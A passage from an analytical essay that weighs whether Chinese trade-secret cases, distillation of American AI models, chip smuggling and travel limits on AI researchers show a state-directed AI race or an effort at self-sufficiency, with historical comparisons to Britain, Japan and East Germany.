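The other state-owned defendant was Pangang Group, a metals company accused of buying the American chemical company DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. This was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the technology a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to obtain it. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang companies.

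A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice said at the time that Liew and a former DuPont engineer had sold the secrets to Chinese state-owned companies for large sums. Pangang's trial began on July 7, 2026, and less than a week later the government dropped the case permanently without giving a reason.

Pangang's lawyers told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that they had argued that Liew repeatedly assured Pangang he could lawfully transfer the technology, that Pangang believed him, and that he hid the theft. They suggested that the government gave up because the judge had limited its evidence, cross-examination had gone badly for it, and the case was so old. The lawyers are not neutral about their own success, but each explanation is plausible.

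In both cases, a court convicted the intermediary but not the state-owned buyer. The repeated use of intermediaries does little to show whether China was deliberately racing or the buyers had purely commercial aims. A state that was racing might use intermediaries so that it could deny knowledge of the theft, but a company with purely commercial aims would hire them too, and intermediaries also deceive honest buyers.

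The allegation that officials enlisted Liew is much more informative because it describes the state taking the initiative. If it is true, Chinese officials were willing to seek out an American company's technology to make white pigment, decades before anyone spoke of an AI race. Such behavior does not depend on an AI race, though it could easily extend to AI.

### Samsung, SK hynix and CXMT

South Korean cases help test whether this pattern comes from the way American prosecutors work. South Korean courts have convicted several former employees of Samsung and SK hynix, the two Korean memory manufacturers, which compete with Micron. In the largest cases, the technology went to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a company in Hefei, China.

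In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won (about $139,000) for leaking Samsung's 18-nanometer DRAM technology to CXMT, according to DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeals court cut the prison term to six years in July because Kim had cooperated with prosecutors, according to Financial News' *Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced to 6 Years in Second Trial* (2025).

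The Miami Herald reports that appeals judges found Kim had illegally acquired Samsung's secrets and used them in China. The judges also overturned parts of the earlier acquittals of two people connected with a partner company. One received three months in prison and the other a suspended two-month sentence. The partial acquittals suggest that the trial court did not simply accept the prosecutors' allegations.

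In a second Samsung case, a 56-year-old former researcher surnamed Jeon received a seven-year prison sentence on April 22, 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, Jeon colluded with a former Samsung executive named Kim to leak DRAM process technology while moving to CXMT. Kim appears to be the same person as in the earlier case. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison* puts the price of the secrets at about $2 million.

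Jeon was one of ten people indicted in 2025 over leaks to CXMT. Reuters reports that South Korean authorities said the leaks helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips that supply data quickly to AI processors. This is the most direct connection to AI in any of the memory cases, but it is an assessment by the authorities who brought the case. High-bandwidth memory also requires difficult stacking and packaging techniques, as well as good DRAM.

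In a smaller case, the Seoul High Court in the summer of 2026 upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee, also surnamed Kim, who had taken technical data to help him get a job at a Huawei subsidiary, according to Baek (2026), in *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets*. The conviction does not show that Huawei requested the data, because an employee may take files to impress a new employer without being asked.

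These rulings make it hard to dismiss the theft of memory technology as an invention of the Justice Department. South Korea has its own police, prosecutors and judges, and it had no China Initiative. But it has a national interest in the outcome, because memory chips are among its most important industries, and its prosecutors may be as eager as American ones to protect a leading company. PC Gamer's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment* reports that the court that sentenced Jeon treated the leak as an injury to the country as well as to Samsung.

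The convictions also prove less about the Chinese state than about the engineers. In Jeon's case, the court found that the data was a "national core technology" and that Jeon had conspired to leak it. Neither finding required evidence that a Chinese official had asked for the data or knew about it. South Korean prosecutors can win a heavy sentence without proving intent to benefit the Chinese state, the element on which the espionage charges against Ding failed.

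### What CXMT did with state money

Unlike Jinhua, CXMT became a large manufacturer. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). It has reportedly delivered samples of high-bandwidth memory to Huawei and other Chinese AI customers, though Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* describes CXMT as a few generations behind the leading manufacturers.

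The Korean judges found that Kim had used Samsung's secrets in China, but it is unclear how much of CXMT's success depends on them. A worldwide memory shortage helped Chinese manufacturers win smaller customers whom the big suppliers were neglecting, according to Caixin's *Memory Shortage Creates Space for China's Lesser-Known Chipmakers* (2025). CXMT also had years to improve its own processes and enough money to sustain larger losses than most private companies could.

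Much of that money came from the state. Before its IPO, CXMT relied mainly on the governments and state-owned investors of Hefei and the surrounding Anhui province, China's national chip investment fund and other financial institutions, according to TrendForce. In May 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange cleared it to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), according to Caixin's *ChangXin Clears Key Hurdle for Record STAR Market IPO* (2026). CXMT's largest shareholder holds 21.67% and the company has no controlling shareholder, according to the prospectus, translated by saranormous (2025).

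Such a company has to satisfy both local officials, who want jobs, taxes and a successful industry, and outside investors, who want a return. Its managers can do this by hiring a Samsung engineer who knows how to raise output. Officials, investors and managers all have reason to want that engineer, even without an instruction from Beijing.

The Economic Espionage Act defines foreign instrumentalities more broadly than the law on foreign states' immunity does, so stealing trade secrets for a company can count as espionage even if the company does not share the state's immunity from prosecution. In 2021, for example, the Ninth Circuit held that Pangang could not claim that immunity because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority of it.

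State funding would be stronger evidence that the state directed the thefts if thieves could choose between state-funded and private buyers and regularly chose the state-funded ones. They had almost no choice in DRAM. Caixin described CXMT in late 2025 as China's only mass producer of DRAM, and newer projects also mix state and private owners. Huawei, the Shenzhen city government and the memory manufacturer SwaySure are reportedly planning a plant to supply memory for Huawei's AI chips, according to it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure*.

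CXMT and Jinhua were both founded in 2016, in different provinces, to make DRAM chips. That looks more like local governments competing for a favored industry than a single national operation, although the central government may have welcomed more than one attempt.

### Chenguang Gong's sensors

Chenguang Gong is the only defendant in these cases with a long record of applying to Chinese talent programs. A dual citizen of the United States and China, he joined a research company near Los Angeles in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. Within four months he had copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Some of the files contained designs for sensors that detect missile launches from space or warn military aircraft of heat-seeking missiles.

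Gong pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution. The charge did not require prosecutors to prove that he meant to help China.

Prosecutors cited Gong's applications to Chinese talent programs as evidence against him. He applied many times between about 2014 and 2022, while working for several American technology companies. In 2014 he sent a contact at a Chinese research institute a plan to make analog-to-digital converters like those his employer produced. These chips turn physical signals into numbers, and he pointed out that they could be used in radar and missile navigation. In 2020 he proposed night-vision sensors and included a video that showed the model number of a former employer's product.

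A 2019 email is more revealing than the applications because Gong was not trying to impress a reviewer. He wrote that, because he worked for an American military company, he "took a risk" by traveling to China for the programs, and that he thought he could contribute to China's "high-end military integrated circuits". Prosecutors argued in their sentencing memorandum that the 2023 theft was the latest of many in which Gong had taken American employers' technology to help China's armed forces.

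Gong's applications to the talent programs are better evidence than Ding's because Gong applied before he started copying, while Ding applied a year and a half after. Gong repeatedly offered to make things that resembled his employers' products, which shows what he was willing to do for China and that he thought the programs might pay for it. His applications do not show that the programs preferred applicants who brought an employer's designs. The Justice Department's account does not mention any program accepting him, and the fact that he applied for eight years may mean he had little success.

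The applications also do not show what Gong intended to do with the 2023 files. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job at one of the company's main competitors and may have wanted them for that job. Investigators found some of the files on devices at his temporary home in California. The Justice Department identified no Chinese recipient and did not say that the designs had reached production anywhere. If he meant them for China, the purpose was probably military, and missile sensors have little to do with an AI race.

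### TSMC and a Japanese supplier

The case involving the most advanced manufacturing technology had no reported connection with China. It concerned a leak from the 2-nanometer process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for the AI chip designer Nvidia. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people, including a former employee of Tokyo Electron, one of the world's biggest makers of chipmaking equipment. Fortune (2025) noted that entities with ties to China had regularly targeted Taiwanese chip companies, but the employer under suspicion in this case, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese.

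The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, had worked at TSMC before moving to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. IMPO's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years* reports that a judge found he used his friendships with former colleagues to obtain TSMC's secrets, then photographed and copied them to help Tokyo Electron's business. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the court sentenced him on April 27, 2026, to ten years in prison under Taiwan's National Security Act and other laws. His sentence is longer than either CXMT sentence.

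The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.8 million), Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*. The company said no confidential data had leaked. Tokyo Electron sells machines and does not make chips, so the secrets would have been useful for winning orders from TSMC, not for copying TSMC's products.

The offense arose because an equipment company wanted to please its customer, although a conviction under a law with "national security" in its name might suggest that a foreign state was involved. If the employer had been a subsidized company in Hefei, many readers would probably have treated the same photographs and old friendships as signs of a national campaign.

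The Japanese case shows that poaching an engineer, and then benefiting from the engineer's old contacts, is a normal way for chip secrets to leak. One case is not enough to show that Chinese companies steal no more than others do.

### Self-sufficiency or a race in AI

| Technology taken | Intended or alleged recipient | Money behind the recipient | Result in court | Did it reach production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
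| Micron's DRAM processes | UMC, then Fujian Jinhua | UMC is a listed company; Chinese state bodies funded Jinhua | UMC guilty on one theft count; Jinhua acquitted | The US blacklist stopped Jinhua months before full-scale production |
| Samsung's DRAM processes | CXMT | Local and national state funds, later public shareholders | Former Samsung employees convicted | Used in China, but its share in CXMT's output is unknown |
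| SK hynix's technical data | A Huawei subsidiary | Huawei | Former employee convicted | Not established |
| Infrared sensor designs | No recipient identified | None identified | Gong guilty on one theft count | Not established |
| TSMC's 2-nanometer process | Tokyo Electron | A listed Japanese company | Former employee convicted; company fined | Tokyo Electron denies that any confidential data leaked |

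In the Chinese memory cases, experienced engineers took manufacturing know-how when they moved to a new employer, and the company that ultimately received it had state funding. This is consistent with China trying to make for itself what it had been buying abroad. At the time of the Jinhua indictment, it was importing about $380 billion worth of chips a year, which was reason enough to want a domestic industry.

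The dates also suggest that self-sufficiency was the original aim. Ho and Wang took Micron's files in 2015 and 2016, before China published its national AI plan in 2017. The 32-nanometer process that UMC was developing for Jinhua was behind the 25-nanometer chips that Micron already made. Wang did take documents on Micron's most advanced DRAM, so the engineers may have hoped to close more of the gap later, but they were starting well behind the leader. Erie (2025), in *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua*, also treats the dispute as part of China's effort to become self-reliant in semiconductors.

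AI has since made the same knowledge more valuable. A company that can make good DRAM is closer to making the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and CXMT's reported samples for Huawei suggest that it is trying. If China is racing now, CXMT can reasonably be considered an asset in that race. But the people who acquired the technology wanted it for phones and computers, so the use of memory chips in AI today isn't evidence of their motives.

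The recent cases could still contain evidence of an AI strategy. If an official, or a company acting on official orders, had requested a specific Samsung process because Chinese AI chips needed it, that would be far more informative than another state shareholder. The reported effort by China's Ministry of State Security to obtain advanced AI chips comes closer to such evidence than any of these convictions. The trade-secret cases most clearly show a market in which engineers could earn a great deal by taking valuable knowledge to Chinese companies, and in which public money helped those companies pay them.

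## State-run theft, open acquisition and the history of catching up

Prosecutors found no official who had asked Linwei Ding for Google's designs, and in the memory-chip cases they could trace state money more easily than state instructions. The case of Xu Yanjun offers direct evidence of state involvement, because Xu was an officer of the Ministry of State Security. He spent years collecting aviation technology from foreign companies, and in November 2021 a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*.

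### How Xu collected aviation secrets

Xu joined the ministry in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial bureau for science and technology intelligence. His job was to procure foreign military and commercial aviation technology, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024). Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies, including Honeywell and the French engine maker Safran, to lecture in China. Before a visit, Chinese engineers with ties to state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing met Xu to learn which technology he wanted. After meeting the guest, they assessed what they had obtained and whether to ask for more. Xu paid the guests' travel expenses and gave them extra money. He often used the name Qu Hui and posed as a director of a provincial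 science association.

In March 2017, David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialized in composite fan blades for jet engines, received an invitation through LinkedIn to speak at the Nanjing university. Zheng replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but before leaving he downloaded five export-controlled training documents without permission. After the talk he received $3,500, which he understood had come from Xu.

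The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. At the bureau's direction, he offered Xu another exchange, this time in Europe. Xu asked him to copy the files onto a portable drive beforehand and to bring his work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes. Phones seized from Xu and a colleague held messages about Xu's intelligence work, and someone remotely wiped another phone soon after the arrest. Investigators recovered a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades.

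A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China that November.

| Evidence | Xu Yanjun | Linwei Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Career intelligence officer | Google engineer and startup founder |
| Tasking | Responsible for obtaining aviation technology; written questions about one engine part | No known request from an official |
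| Communications | Messages to other intelligence officers, using code names | Emails about a job; slides for investors; an application for public support |
| Payment | Xu paid the people he wanted information from | A startup offered a salary; a venture capital firm agreed to invest |
| Who assessed the technology | Engineers linked to state-owned companies and a university | Nobody known outside Ding's own business contacts |

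No publicly known AI prosecution had these features by late 2026. That is only modest evidence that the ministry does not target AI secrets, because the case against Xu required an engineer who agreed to cooperate and an officer willing to travel to a country that would extradite him. The FBI would have had much less evidence if Xu had stayed in Nanjing.

The case proves that part of the Chinese state routinely steals commercial technology, with dedicated staff and a budget. The contents of Xu's phones are evidence against the claim that Americans made up Chinese economic espionage. It is also reasonable to suspect that a ministry that did this for jet engines would do it for AI.

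Still, Xu's work shows that the state directed a theft, not that it expected to overtake anyone. GE was a leader in an engine technology that China wanted to build for itself, the kind of technology a country steals when it is behind. When the trial judge estimated the loss Xu had intended to cause GE, he assumed that a Chinese competitor would take no more than 1% of GE's business for a single year. He chose that figure out of fairness to Xu, so it is not a forecast.

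A conviction for economic espionage does not always establish state direction, though the intelligence service's role in Xu's case was beyond doubt. Xiaoqing Zheng, a different engineer from the one who helped catch Xu, received a two-year sentence for conspiring to commit economic espionage by stealing turbine technology. An appeals court upheld the conviction without requiring proof that a foreign state had directed or coordinated the theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024).

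### What China has said it wants

Xu's case shows state direction, but not as part of an AI race. The evidence of China's ambition in AI comes from its published plans, which contain no instruction to steal. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs and lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

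The plan also calls for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as English translations usually put it. The Chinese word *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major center" is also a possible translation. The phrase about a world-leading level is harder to translate as a weaker claim. Together, the two phrases support the view that China wants to be at the front, though the plan does not name the United States as the country to displace.

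The plan lists only open methods. The State Council wanted more basic research, more AI courses at universities and more recruitment of foreign experts, including through Thousand Talents. It promised to help AI companies buy foreign firms, invest in them and open research centers abroad. The plan contains no order to steal, so it can't be evidence that one exists, though the omission means little because a government would hardly publish such an order.

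Later plans emphasize using AI more than inventing it. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aimed for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and several other fields where China depends on foreign suppliers. These goals concern factories and supply chains at least as much as building the strongest model.

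American officials describe their own aims more bluntly. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). His remark suggests a motive for spying on Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, but it doesn't prove that Washington has ordered it. Similarly, China's plan makes theft of AI technology somewhat more likely than it would be if the government had no interest in AI, but it doesn't show who would steal what.

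### The acquisition system and its legal majority

Besides publishing plans and employing intelligence officers, China has a large system for obtaining foreign technology, through both legal means and theft. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, is the best-known account of it. Despite its title, much of the book describes legal activity. State institutes collect and translate foreign papers and patents. Chinese organizations license technology, invest in companies that own it, set up joint laboratories and encourage scientists to return.

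Researchers at Georgetown's CSET later applied this framework to AI, sorting the channels into legal, illegal and "extralegal" (a gray area). They also described how science diplomats at Chinese embassies look for promising foreign technology and pass investment opportunities to companies at home. Here the state initiates a transfer, or tries to, but the foreign owner can refuse.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants software that finds faults in circuit boards. Its engineers can read the published research and download any code the researchers have released. The company can also license a patent, hire one of the researchers, fund a project in that researcher's old laboratory or buy a share in a startup. American export controls or an investment review might block one of these steps, and an employer might object to another. But the company commits theft only if it obtains something the owner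 has kept secret, for instance by paying an employee for unpublished code.

Open acquisition is unusually productive in AI because researchers publish so much. In a 1991 Chinese manual that Hannas and colleagues drew on, two specialists in defense intelligence estimated that open sources could meet about 80% of the country's needs, even in military technology. They acknowledged that the rest would require special means, including agents who buy or steal information.

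Critics and defenders of this system largely agree on what it contains. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the critics' case that Beijing runs an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" in which hacking, insider theft and collaboration serve the same end. ITIF nevertheless accepts that people moving between countries is legitimate and can benefit innovation. A defender would reply that each legal transfer had a willing, paid seller, and that American universities and companies also learned from Chinese partners.

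The disagreement is about whether legal acts become hostile when a government coordinates them. Critics have a good economic argument for reviewing investments. A startup that sells its technology to a Chinese investor gets the full price, while any harm to American security falls on everyone else, so a willing seller doesn't prove that the United States gained. But this doesn't make the purchase theft, or show that the buyer's government wanted to win a race rather than just to have a better electronics industry.

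The critics are more convincing when they argue that open contacts help spies find targets. Xu's operation depended on lecture invitations, and local engineers who attended the lectures could find out which guests knew something valuable and were willing to talk. But universities issue many such invitations, so an invitation alone is poor evidence that an intelligence officer is involved. In Xu's case, the suspicious signs were the false name, the cash and the request for a work computer.

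The system covers many fields and nearly all of it existed before the 2017 plan, which fits a country trying to catch up in everything. Officials could also use it to race for AI. The most useful evidence of that would be a change, such as embassies or intelligence officers suddenly giving AI priority over other fields.

### Distillation of American models

The largest recent dispute is about distillation. Developers distill a stronger model by sending it many questions and training their own model on the good answers. They don't need the stronger model's code or weights.

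Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described the procedure in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Their paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, and that companies were selling software to automate it.

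In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development.

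Some of this conduct is plainly evasive. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and a developer with permission would not need to disguise its requests. But breaking terms of use is not the same as stealing a trade secret. AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, though American officials warned Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended the technique as standard and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no specific commitments.

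China's public replies were angrier. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms for it (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). If that is true, it supports the ministry's point that distillation is normal, but it doesn't excuse using disguised accounts.

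The American agencies named companies, models, methods and approximate dates, which can be checked, so Chen and Li overstate when they complain that the agencies provided no evidence. Some of the details about DeepSeek do look wrong. The agencies wrote that it distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the stated period and months after R1, which first appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, in which case only the dates are mistaken. Either way, the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the agencies' more detailed claims, including how much each Chinese model owes to distillation.

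People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still have to train the new model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A company that only distilled would struggle to overtake the developer of the original model, but it could use distillation to save time and put its effort into other work.

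There is little evidence that the Chinese state directs companies to distill American models. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distill American models. That is what one would expect from the AI Plus policy. The American agencies alleged only that the government was probably aware of the distillation, which is easy to believe because Chinese researchers publish papers about it.

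One report suggests that companies and regulators are at odds. China's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo story summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). If the story is right, the Chinese state is worried about what its companies give away while they collect answers from an American model. The investigation is more consistent with companies acting on their own initiative, although a government that had ordered the collection could still object to careless handling of user data.

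Some state bodies have distilled American models themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In these projects the user is the state, or close to it, and the purpose is defense. This is the most direct public evidence that state institutions take capabilities from American AI. But unlike Xu, the researchers published their methods openly, and a military that adopts the best tools available could as easily be trying to keep up as to get ahead.

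Commercial competition explains most of what the six companies allegedly did. Each needs a better model than the others, and buying answers from Claude or GPT is cheaper than working out how to produce them independently. American chip controls strengthen the motive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive when computing power is short because the result of one expensive query can be reused. Without the controls, there would probably be less distillation, but some developers would still do it to save money, even with plenty of chips.

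### Smuggled chips

Smugglers of AI chips usually pay for them, often at a high premium, so the manufacturer doesn't lose any secrets and often doesn't lose a sale. But the smugglers break American export law, which has barred the sale of Nvidia's most powerful chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022.

The trade is large, though its size is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas businessman and his company admitted their part in a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had labeled the chips with a fake company's name. Brokers can make a lot of money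 this way without any instruction from Beijing.

On the day of that announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. A chip that was illegal to export to China in the spring could therefore be sold there legally by the winter, although Chinese buyers' reasons for wanting it had not changed. The US government has since reversed direction again, saying in November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Smuggling of this kind is almost by definition a response to export controls, because Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips openly when they could.

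Reports conflict on whether the state directs the smuggling. The working group reportedly set up at the Ministry of State Security to help companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips would amount to state direction. But in October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had stepped up inspections at major ports to keep out Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, because officials wanted companies to buy from Chinese manufacturers. Policy may have changed between the two reports, or the security ministry may want chips now while the industrial planners want customers for Huawei. Either way, it is difficult to see a single plan behind both actions.

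If the account of the working group is correct, it is still the best public evidence that China's intelligence service treats AI as a priority, whether China aims to win or only to keep up.

### Limits on travel by AI staff

How the state treats its own AI researchers may be more revealing than what companies buy or copy, because the burden falls on people China has spent years trying to attract. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before traveling abroad. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately confirm it.

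Such travel limits used to apply mainly to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. By late September they had reportedly reached the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who needed permission even for short trips. Summarizing Bloomberg's report in *怕都跑去美國？*, 黃 (2026) notes that this was not a complete ban on leaving and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every family.

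Under new national rules that took effect on September 15, China can stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology import and export regulations and endanger its "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how far this power extends.

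Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, was apparently one cause of the tightening. InternetUA reports that Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and people after the purchase. They feared that an American company would acquire Chinese AI by the legal means that China has long used to acquire foreign technology. The Chinese government later forced Meta to undo the deal.

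The travel limits are good evidence that the state regards AI researchers as a strategic asset. China is more likely to impose them if it sees itself in a contest than if it only wants a profitable software industry, since governments seldom require game designers' families to get permission to travel. Even so, the policy is defensive. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carried Bloomberg's interpretation that China wanted to safeguard its technology and "catch up to the US".

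The travel limits may also hurt China's ability to compete, which they are meant to strengthen. Thousand Talents let scientists divide their time between countries because the best ones would not commit to moving home. An ambitious researcher who now expects to need a permit for every conference might leave China early in their career or stay abroad.

### How other countries caught up

Britain tried something similar in the eighteenth century, when it led the world in textile machinery. Its laws banned skilled workers from emigrating and machines from being exported. Americans set out to get both. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed for New York in 1789 disguised as a farm laborer. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by machine for a merchant in Rhode Island. Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, studied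 the power loom on a tour of British mills and had a version built in Massachusetts.

Slater and Lowell wanted profit, as Ding did, but the American government approved of what they did. In his *Report on Manufactures* of 1791, Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, proposed rewards for people who brought valuable inventions and secrets from abroad. Tench Coxe, who became Hamilton's assistant, had earlier paid an agent to go to Britain and copy textile machines. The young United States combined private ambition with official encouragement, and some readers find much the same combination sinister in China. American leaders wanted to stop depending on British cloth. They had no plan to overtake British industry by a certain year, though American industry eventually overtook it.

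The American example shows that a government can welcome stolen technology for reasons of development alone, but its comparison with China has limits. Textile secrets had no direct military use, and the United States of 1790 was a small farming country, while China is already the second-strongest AI power. Past American copying also does not make present Chinese theft legal or harmless.

Japan's case is more recent and involves more similar technology. In June 1982 the FBI arrested Hitachi employees and charged others in Japan with trying to buy stolen secrets about IBM's newest computers. Hitachi already had some of IBM's confidential design books and wanted the rest. It paid more than half a million dollars to people who offered to supply them, but they worked for a Silicon Valley consulting firm that the FBI had set up as a front. Hitachi pleaded guilty the following February and paid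 a $10,000 fine.

Hitachi sold computers that could run IBM's software, so it needed to know what IBM would do next, and that need is enough to explain the theft. Prosecutors charged Hitachi and its staff, not Japan's trade ministry. An observer could still have seen a state-directed race in the theft, the government's subsidies and its published goal. At the time, the ministry was openly helping the country's computer industry to compete with IBM and had just launched a national AI project, the Fifth Generation program.

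East Germany is the clearest historical example of systematic, state-run industrial espionage. Its foreign intelligence service kept a register, which survives, of the information its informants supplied. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the register to measure what the spying achieved between 1970 and 1989. They compared the number of reports relevant to each industry with later changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany (productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital).

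The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. The economists estimated that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points wider. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality reports. The estimate assumes that nothing else helped the industries receiving the most stolen information at the same time, though the result held up when the economists accounted for other kinds of technology transfer.

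So state-run theft can benefit a country without making it a leader. East Germany remained far behind West Germany until it ceased to exist. Its spies could deliver designs, but its factories had poor equipment and faced little competition. China's companies are much better placed to use what they obtain, and Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany gained most from espionage in industries already near the West German level. On that evidence, stolen AI secrets would be more useful to China now than in 2017.

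East Germany also spied because a Western embargo kept it from buying much of the technology it wanted. China still has many legal ways to learn, from published papers to open models, but the most advanced chips and some American AI services are closed to it. Each new restriction makes theft and smuggling more valuable compared with buying legally. We would therefore expect more theft and smuggling after 2022, even if China's aims in AI had not changed.

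## The China Initiative and the charge of inflated prosecution

The Justice Department started the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, about three weeks after the United States announced Xu Yanjun's extradition, and ended it in February 2022. Agents and prosecutors caught some real thieves, but they also charged a series of university scientists with hiding jobs or money in China. Most of the argument about inflated prosecution comes from the scientists' cases, because prosecutors usually did not allege that the scientists had taken any secrets.

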